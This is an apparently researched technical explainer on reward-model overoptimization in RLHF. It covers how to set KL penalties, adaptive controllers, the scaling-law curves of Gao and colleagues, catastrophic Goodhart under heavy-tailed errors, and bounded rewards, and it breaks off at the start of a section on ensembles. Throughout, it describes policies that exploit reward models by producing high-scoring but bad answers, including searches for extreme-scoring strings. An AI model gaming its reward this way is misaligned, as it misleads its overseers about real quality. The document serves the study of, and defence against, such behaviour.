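# Setting the strength of pessimism when optimizing against a learned reward

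## Reward models, overoptimization and the strength of pessimism

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of quality. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is called the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. The two agree fairly well on ordinary answers, but under strong enough optimization the language model produces high-scoring answers that are bad. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking.

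The usual remedy is some form of pessimism. An engineer can keep the language model's behaviour close to what it was before optimization, or can lower scores that rest on little evidence. Either way, the engineer has to choose how strong the pessimism should be, because too little leaves the overoptimization in place and too much discards real improvements.

### From pairwise choices to a score

A labeler sees a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. To turn many such choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives it, the probability of choosing y₁ is

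P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

where r is the score. Only the gap between the two scores matters: a gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs by minimizing the average of −log P(the answer that the labeler chose), which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible.

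Because only gaps matter, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted it so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The size of the unit is a bigger problem, because if labelers always prefer one answer to another, a wider gap always lowers the loss and the data don't limit how wide it can get. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) objects to the whole approach for this reason. It argues that the formula captures which answer people prefer but not by how much, so the difference between proxy and true reward can grow without bound even when the fit is perfect.

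### Optimizing against the score

A policy is a language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. The reference policy is the model before it is optimized for reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

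Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the reference policy, and the standard measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer which the reference policy would give once in a million draws has a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. For best-of-N the literature long used the formula

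KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which comes to 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large N becomes, the true divergence never passes log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows forever. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the likeliest single answer is far below one. A paragraph of free text will usually meet that condition at moderate N; a yes-or-no answer will not.

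Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so engineers usually control the distance by putting it into the objective. The policy should maximize

average proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of distance. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result back into the objective. What comes out is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*.

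Suppose the reference policy gives answer A nine times in ten and answer B once in ten, and the proxy scores B one point higher. The optimal policy gives B 11% of the time at β = 10, 23% of the time at β = 1, and practically always at β = 0.1. If the extra point is an error in the reward model, that error almost entirely determines the policy's answer at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues observe more generally that the proxy's error enters the solution as exp(error/β), so lowering β amplifies it exponentially.

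The solution depends on r and β only through their ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The data only loosely determine the scale of the scores, so a value of β that worked with one reward model may not work with the next.

Reinforcement learning in practice also falls short of the tilted policy π*, which textbooks give as its solution and which earns the most proxy reward possible for its KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close common methods come to this limit on summarization and on safe answering. Best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, stayed close to it. PPO and its relative GRPO stayed well below it at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search over their settings.

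### Why the two rewards part

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at its training task, even on new prompts, but that task is to score well with the reward model. His examples of overoptimization are long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare tokens (words or fragments of words) whose repetition happens to raise the score.

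Two mechanisms explain most overoptimization, and they have different consequences. The first is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Some answers then score highly because they are good, and others because the error was in their favour. Each extra point of proxy reward brings on average Var(true)/[Var(true) + Var(error)] points of true reward, which is half a point if the variances are equal. True reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but on average it still rises.

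For the true reward to fall, something else must happen, most likely that the optimized answers move outside the range of the reward model's training data. Longer summaries may well be better within that range, but a reward model that learns "longer is better" will keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Stiennon and colleagues found this kind of bias. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

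They also trained policies against an early version of their reward model at a range of KL coefficients, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were anticorrelated with the labelers' preferences.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Human ratings are too expensive for drawing such a curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a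 GPT-3 policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way. Apart from one separate test of the KL penalty, they ran PPO with no penalty.

Gao and colleagues include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among their samples. With N = 10, a proxy of 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored well. With N = 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score below zero. With N = 30,000, it selected a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that single questions do not follow a clean trend. The gold model is also only a reward model, so its higher score for the pothole does not necessarily make that the better answer.

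Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. Averaged over many prompts, the gain in gold score over the reference policy closely follows d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning. In both formulas, a determines the early rise and b determines the decline.

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-N, the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1.

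| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| d at the peak | a/2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/4b | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| d at which the gain is back to zero | a/b | exp(a/b) |
| Share of the peak gain at half the peak's d | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice the peak's d | 0% | 61% |

(One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score for best-of-N. It is the place of the maximum; the height is a²/4b.)

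With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the second form peaks at d = exp(2.33), about 10.3, which is a KL divergence of about 106 nats. The gain there is 0.3 × 10.3, or about 3.1, and it falls to zero by d = 28, or 786 nats. If b is 0.25 instead, the peak moves to d = 20.1, or 403 nats, nearly four times the KL divergence. The same change in the best-of-N form multiplies the peak's KL divergence by only 1.44. Choosing the right amount of optimization from a fitted reinforcement-learning curve therefore requires a very good estimate of a/b.

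Gao and colleagues chose the forms by trying several, which raises the question of how far to trust them. The best-of-N form has strong support. They settled on it using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning form has less support, and it cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. That paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

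Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, a stayed almost constant across reward-model sizes, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. By the formula above, when b falls and a is fixed, the peak is higher and comes at a larger KL divergence. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with size, and b again fell. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to answers leaving the reward model's training distribution, and they interpret its fall as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although two sizes are limited evidence. Gao and colleagues also expected the curves to stop fitting once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

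With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. More data helped above that level, but a and b did not vary with the amount of data in any simple way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL budget K, the achievable gain grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of m draws exceeds the average by at most √(2 log m) standard deviations. The gain therefore cannot grow faster than √(log M), and raising the KL budget much beyond log M only adds error.

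The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, without label noise, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the square root rests more on theory than on the data. The tests distinguished the two only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Either way, 500 times as much data raises the recommended budget by log 500, or 6.2 nats.

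The six nats here and the 106 in the worked example are not directly comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimization across methods, so a KL budget derived for one method cannot be applied unchanged to another.

### Two forms of pessimism

β expresses pessimism by keeping the policy close to the reference policy. An explicit KL budget, a small N, or stopping training near the overoptimization point does the same. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) locates this point, which it calls the "proxy point", during training. Too little pessimism lets the policy go past the peak, while too much leaves it hardly changed and wastes the labelers' work. Going too far loses more than stopping short, so an engineer who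 has to guess the best distance should guess low. On Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve, a policy that stops at half the best distance d keeps 85% of the possible gain, while one that goes to twice that distance keeps 61%. On the best-of-N curve, going to twice the best distance loses the entire gain.

This form is weak because distance is a crude measure of danger. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, and some small, targeted changes can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. A distance penalty also penalizes good and bad new answers equally if they are equally distant.

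Marking down uncertain scores is meant to be more selective. It replaces each score with a lower confidence bound, which is the score minus k times a measure of its uncertainty. A common variant trains several reward models and subtracts λ times the variance of their scores from the mean. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and answer B scores 2.6 with an uncertainty of 1.0. B wins without a markdown, but A wins once k exceeds 0.75. If k is too small, B wins on a score that may be high only by chance. If k is too large, the procedure favors answers that resemble the reward model's training data, even when their scores are low. For example, a bland answer C that scores 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.05 beats both A and B at k = 6. No value of k catches errors where the score is wrong but the measured uncertainty is small.

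The first form needs a reference policy worth staying near, and the second needs uncertainty estimates that are large where the reward model is wrong. An engineer can use both, but then has two strengths to set.

### What would make a setting principled

Proposed rules for the strength range from a coefficient that someone tunes by trial to conformal methods, statistical procedures that turn an error rate the user declares acceptable into a threshold. Four questions make them comparable:

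1. What goes in: which data, labels, models and assumptions does the rule need?
2. What comes out: a coefficient, a distance, a stopping time, a threshold?
3. What does the rule guarantee, and under which conditions?
4. What does someone still choose by hand?

Here, a setting is principled if the strength of pessimism follows from a stated goal and measured data, and comes with a guarantee whose conditions someone can check. A coefficient that did well in a sweep does not meet this standard, even if the resulting model is good, and neither does a theorem about quantities that nobody can measure.

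The budget rule of Aouad and colleagues comes close to setting the strength of pessimism. It gives a KL budget of the order of log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The theorem behind it gives an upper bound on the gain of any policy and shows that a suitable choice of comparisons and reference policy attains that bound up to a constant factor. But the theorem assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and an engineer with only human labels never observes those rewards. The engineer isn't given p either. The rule determines how fast the budget should grow with the data, but the engineer still has to choose the budget itself.

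## The KL penalty with a fixed or adaptive coefficient

The most direct way to set the strength of pessimism is to choose a value of β, train the policy and look at the result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a search over coefficients for OpenAI's InstructGPT, in which people rated the resulting answers. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor answers, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

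Such a search needs new human ratings for every coefficient it tests, and there is little reason to expect the chosen coefficient to carry over to the next model.

### Why one coefficient gives different distances

The most obvious reason is the scale of the scores. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives answer B one time in ten, and the proxy scores B one point above answer A. At β = 1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 0.07 nats from the reference. If the reward model's scores double, the same β gives a divergence of 0.41 nats, more than five times as large.

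Ziegler and colleagues partly addressed this problem by rescaling their reward model so that its scores for the reference policy's answers had mean 0 and variance 1. GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt separately. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation s of the group's scores. This is equivalent to multiplying β by s on the scale of the raw scores. The penalty is therefore much weaker for a prompt whose answers score nearly alike than for one whose answers' scores differ widely, even though small differences in score may well be noise.

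However, fixing the unit of the reward does not set the strength of the penalty. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, both on raw reward scores and on rewards standardized by their running mean and standard deviation. Another language model then compared the answers with those from before reinforcement learning, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. After a correction for length, the standardized version won 0.03% of the comparisons and the raw-score version won 0.10%.

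The same β can also produce quite different amounts of pessimism depending on when training stops. The tilted policy π* is the optimum for a given β, and training usually stops well before reaching it. On a test task, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and an estimate of the optimum after 2 million sampled answers, and longer training largely closed it. Gao and colleagues observed that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

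Ziegler and colleagues sometimes got quite different KL divergences from runs that differed only in their random seed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the same β also gives different KL divergences across model sizes, which makes the models hard to compare.

A fixed β does guarantee something. The reference policy has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so any policy that beats it on the penalized objective must satisfy

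KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (gain in proxy reward) / β

This bound limits the distance only to the extent that the proxy reward is limited, and overoptimization inflates the proxy reward. The bound also doesn't involve the true reward.

### Controllers that adjust the coefficient

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, remark that it is hard to find one coefficient that works well across problems, or even within one problem as learning proceeds. They describe a rule that adjusts the coefficient automatically. Call the coefficient ω (the original paper writes β). Each round has three steps:

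1. Improve the policy on the sampled data, with a penalty of ω times the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.
2. Measure that divergence, d.
3. If d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve ω. If d is above 1.5 times the target, double ω. Otherwise leave it alone.

The distance in this rule is the distance from the policy of the previous round, whereas the β of RLHF penalizes distance from the reference policy. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write the two penalties in one objective:

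average advantage − ω · KL(π_old ‖ π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the advantage is the amount by which a choice of token beats the policy's expected result. ω limits how fast the policy moves, and β limits how far it gets. A policy can take a thousand small steps and end up a long way from the reference policy, so a well-tuned ω is no protection against overoptimization.

Schulman and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with fixed coefficients on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Fixed coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69. The adaptive rule scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71 with targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, a very small advantage. Clipping, which removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20% in one round, scored 0.82 and became the standard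 form of PPO. Because the tasks had exact rewards, the comparison is evidence about stable training, not about errors in a reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues built a gentler controller for the distance from the reference policy. After each batch it computes a relative error and clips it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2:

e = clip[(measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2]

It then multiplies β by 1 + K·e, with a gain K of 0.1.

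Suppose the target KL is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the KL stays at 9, β doubles after about 35 updates, since 1.02³⁵ is 2.0. With batches of 1,024 answers, 35 updates take about 36,000 of the run's 2 million answers, so the controller can move β by several orders of magnitude during the run. The corrections shrink as the KL nears the target, with β rising by 1% per update at 6.6 nats and staying constant at 6. The doubling-and-halving rule, by contrast, would leave the coefficient unchanged at 9 nats, which is exactly 1.5 times the target, and would double it at once at 9.1.

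Ziegler and colleagues' controller stops adjusting β only when the policy's KL divergence equals the target. For the optimal policy, raising β always lowers the KL divergence unless all answers score the same, so each attainable KL divergence corresponds to one β. The controller is in effect a numerical method for finding the β that gives the target KL divergence. Its starting value, gain and clipping range affect how quickly and smoothly β converges, but not the value it reaches if it settles.

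In the example with answers A and B, a controller with a target of 0.07 nats settles at β = 1. If the scores double, it settles at β = 2 and the policy stays the same. The controller therefore corrects for the scale of the scores, and for differences between seeds and model sizes. But its input doesn't depend on whether the proxy is right, so it would still hold the policy at 0.07 nats if B's extra point were an error.

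Later versions change the details:

| Controller | Distance from | Change in the coefficient | Constants to set besides the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | previous policy | doubles or halves outside a band | band of 1.5, factor of 2 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | reference policy | at most 2% per update | clip of 0.2, gain of 0.1 |
| *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) | reference policy | at most 4% per update | clip of 0.2, gain of 0.2 |
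| *PowerGenie* (2026), a system that designs power-converter circuits | reference policy | factor exp[g · (KL − target)] | gain g, smallest and largest β |

The bounds on β in *PowerGenie* are a reasonable precaution, but if β reaches one, the controller can no longer hold its target and the hand-set bound determines the penalty's strength. *PowerGenie* also uses an absolute error, whereas Ziegler and colleagues use a relative one, so with the same gain its controller reacts ten times as strongly when the distances are ten times as large.

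β can move a great deal within a single run. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* held the KL divergence at 0.15 with a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, β had a median of 0.13 but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, a factor of 155. The earlier study that this work builds on had kept β constant within each run, at 0.1 by default, and had tried other values in separate runs. The main findings came out the same under a fixed coefficient, so in this case the controller mostly made runs comparable.

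A controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) ran PPO with an adaptive controller from a starting coefficient of 0.05, and the reward began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far from the original that the KL term dominated the reward. A policy that has overshot its KL target can usually return only by giving up proxy reward. Whether the true reward also falls depends on whether the policy had passed the overoptimization point, which the proxy reward curve doesn't show.

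The controllers above apply one coefficient to all prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also normally uses a constant β, and Lambert lists this static penalty among its differences from reinforcement learning. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead sets a coefficient for each training pair at each step. In the tilted policy, dividing β by s raises the ratio π*/π_ref to the power s. The method can therefore use the outputs of the current and reference policies to estimate, token by token, what a slightly larger or smaller β would have produced. This takes almost no extra compute, because DPO already computes both sets of outputs. The method adapts the penalty to how the policy treats each pair, not to how reliable the preference label is.

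### Where the target comes from

With a controller, the engineer chooses a distance in nats instead of a coefficient. This is an improvement because a distance means the same thing across reward scales, but the engineer still has to choose it. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats when training for vivid description, 10 for positive sentiment, and 8 in a test with simulated labels. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* describes the target only as user-specified. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses 0.15 to overlap with the distances in the earlier study and to avoid reward hacking. Both reasons are sensible, but neither involves calculating the best distance.

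A KL target from one project may not suit another whose answers differ in length. Brown and colleagues explain that the KL divergence of an answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. Ziegler and colleagues' story continuations had 24 tokens, so a target of 6 nats allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token. The same target for a 75-token summary would allow an average of 0.08. An engineer who copies a target has to know whether it applies to a token or to an answer, and how long the original answers were.

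The best KL target for a given task also depends on how fresh the labels are. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning curve to k rounds, each of which starts with a reward model trained on new labels. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d, the square roots of the KL divergence, add up across rounds. The gain in true reward is then d(a − b·log d + b·log k), which peaks at k times the old d, or k² times the old KL divergence. Under these assumptions, two rounds of labelling would justify four times the KL budget of one round, though the formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

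Ziegler and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Collecting labels throughout training gave better summaries than collecting them all beforehand. Labelers preferred the policy with continuous collection 65% of the time on news articles and 64% on Reddit posts, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The timing made no difference on the style tasks.

### Whether the penalty does more than stop training early

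Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve its answers at a given KL divergence. They trained a policy against a proxy reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters, using several penalties. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, which is why they liken it to early stopping.

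At a given distance from the initial policy, policies trained with a penalty earned more proxy reward but not measurably more gold reward. An engineer who saw only the proxy would conclude that the penalty had improved the policy. Gao and colleagues therefore used no penalty in their other experiments. They also noticed that PPO's limit on the size of each step seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and say they do not know why. They warn that the penalty result may be sensitive to the training settings, and it comes from one setup with a simulated judge.

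If the result holds more widely, choosing β, a target KL or a stopping time is the same problem. In each case, the engineer picks a point on a curve of true reward without knowing where it peaks.

More recent experiments confirm that the strength matters but don't settle this point. Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO training over two epochs. The proxy reward fell, and the policy's answers beat the reference policy's more often, as one would expect if training at β = 0.01 went past the overoptimization point. But they plotted the results against the number of training examples rather than KL, so the weaker penalty might have done equally well if training had stopped earlier. The best value in this experiment, 0.1, is at least five times the best value for InstructGPT.

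Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, object that a KL penalty restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. They instead penalize the drop in the total size of the activations across the network's last layer, which they found to be unusually large for answers that exploit the reward model. On a test of helpfulness with Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred their method's answers in 76% of cases and plain PPO's in 7%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 59% and 11%. Their method's margin was also smaller against PPO with a KL penalty than against plain PPO on the other three test sets, which suggests indirectly that the KL penalty helped. How much better their method is than the KL penalty depends on how well β suited each task. The new penalty also has a coefficient to tune.

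### When reward errors have heavy tails

All of this assumes that a small distance from the reference policy keeps the damage small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy produces answers with extreme errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, as it does for power laws. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

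The proof works by construction. Take a high threshold t, and change the policy so that its answers score above t with probability 10/t, leaving everything else in proportion. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, because a fraction 10/t of the answers now earns more than t. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) · log[(10/t) / P(score above t under the reference policy)]

Here is that cost for a power law, with P(score above t) = t⁻³, and for an exponential tail, with P(score above t) = e⁻ᵗ:

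| | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New probability of a score above t | 1% | 0.001% |
| KL divergence, power law | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| KL divergence, exponential tail | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the power law, the same gain becomes cheaper as the threshold rises, until it costs practically nothing. The policy behaves exactly like the reference policy almost always, and very rarely gives an answer with an enormous score. With the exponential tail the cost stays near 10 nats. (A chi-squared penalty, which weighs large increases in probability more heavily, would make the power-law change very expensive.)

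If the true reward has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the gain in true reward near zero. The policy then has a huge proxy reward but almost no true improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising β does not help. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty on the last power-law policy is only 0.3 points, against a gain of at least 10.

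The theorem shows that such policies exist and score well, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed β, it is more likely that proxy reward and KL both grow, in which case the true reward may grow too. They are more worried about a cap on KL or a controller like Ziegler and colleagues', because a policy that has reached its allowed KL can raise proxy reward only by reallocating that KL. Suppose the policy can vary the quality of ordinary answers, the frequency of exploits and the severity of exploits. Making exploits more severe while letting quality slip then raises proxy reward more than making exploits rarer. This argument is informal and uses a toy model. If it is right, the fixed KL that makes a controller attractive is a weakness under heavy-tailed errors.

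If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. A KL penalty works in this case in the sense that weakening it enough always increases the true reward. But then there is no overoptimization point, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any positive β to a smaller one.

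Gao and colleagues did observe a peak, and Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to dependence between error and quality. Their example is simple. Let the quality of answers follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others get no error. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with lucky errors, so that the average quality of the selected answers never gets far, however strict the selection. (The paper puts its limit at 0. For normal errors it should be 1, the upper end of the middling range, but the point is the same.)

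Kwa and colleagues tested which case real reward models resemble, using Starling 7B-alpha and a small model based on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues then searched for strings with extreme scores, using an optimization method developed for attacks on language models. The best string scored 1.9 points above the Llama average, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

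This is decent evidence that the exploit does not work on these two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, both models are small by current standards, and a light tail in the scores suggests but does not prove a light tail in the errors. An engineer could repeat the test on a new reward model, but failing to find a heavy tail would not rule one out.

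Bounding the reward removes the problem because a bounded quantity has no heavy tail. Fu and colleagues replace the score r with sigmoid(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a reference answer and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. With the reward between 0 and 1, the inequality above implies that any policy that beats the reference policy on the penalized objective has a KL divergence from it of at most 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1.

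Fu and colleagues found that, on AlpacaEval 2.0, PPO with this bounded reward won 70.8% of comparisons against the model before reinforcement learning, while PPO on raw scores won 0.1%. Most changes to β have a smaller effect. The bounded reward is itself a form of pessimism, because its shape, which the designer chooses, gives almost no credit for raising an already high score. Kwa and colleagues add that bounding does harm when the true reward has a heavy tail. For example, a trading program with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid a huge loss.

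### Dropping the penalty when a rule checks the answer

For mathematics problems with known answers, a program that checks the final answer can replace the reward model. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses such a reward, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, and removes the KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's earlier training of the same base model reached 47% with twice as many steps.

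*DAPO* justifies removing the KL penalty by saying that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from the initial model, so the restriction is unnecessary. This explains why a penalty would get in the way, but not why dropping it is safe, since a policy that exploits a reward model also moves far from where it began. A better reason is that the reward is rule-based, and a reliable check leaves much less error to exploit. The developers also rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, to keep the answer-checking program from misreading formulas.

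The size of the benefit from removing the KL penalty is unknown. The published breakdown of *DAPO*'s results starts from a 30% baseline and lists gains of 1 to 8 points for each of five other changes, but it doesn't include this one. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, followed *DAPO* in leaving the penalty out.

*DAPO* also retains some restraint through PPO's clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability to 0.2 downwards and 0.28 upwards. Like ω, this limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total. β = 0 is then defensible for a reward with few errors. This doesn't set a precedent for learned reward models, for which zero was a poor choice in the InstructGPT search.

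### Estimating the trade-off before training

Until recently an engineer who wanted to know what distance a given β would produce had to train a policy and measure it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give formulas that need only samples from the reference policy. Draw n answers to a prompt, score each one, and give answer i the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / [exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(rₙ/β)]

The weighted average of the scores estimates the proxy reward of the optimal policy at that β. Its KL divergence is approximately

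(weighted average score)/β − log[average of exp(rᵢ/β)]

Suppose nine of ten sampled answers score 0 and one scores 1. At β = 1, the weighted average score is 0.23 and the second term is log 1.17, or 0.16, so the estimated KL divergence is 0.07 nats, as in the example with answers A and B. Repeating the calculation on the same samples for many values of β traces the whole frontier of proxy reward against KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as n grows. Ziegler and colleagues used the same reweighting in 2019 to judge how close PPO came to the optimum.

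The method can never estimate a KL divergence above log n from n weighted answers. A thousand samples per prompt cover at most 6.9 nats, and a target of 10 nats needs at least 22,000, in practice many more. Ziegler and colleagues found the estimate impractical to compute at larger distances. The method also describes the optimal policy, whereas PPO and GRPO remained well below the optimal reward-KL frontier in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests. The β that gives 5 nats by this estimate may therefore give another distance in training, which a controller can correct.

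A variation on the first formula is the most useful part for setting the strength of pessimism. The weights still come from the proxy, but the engineer can use them to average any other measure of quality. If people rated the same n answers, the weighted average of their ratings would estimate the true reward at every β, and the engineer could pick the β where it peaks before training anything. But at small β, nearly all the weight falls on a few top-scoring answers, so the estimate depends on a few human ratings in the range where overoptimization begins.

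## Subtracting disagreement among reward models

Marking down uncertain scores requires an estimate of how uncertain each score is, but a single reward model outputs only the score. The usual solution is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores for the same answer differ.

### Three ways to combine the scores

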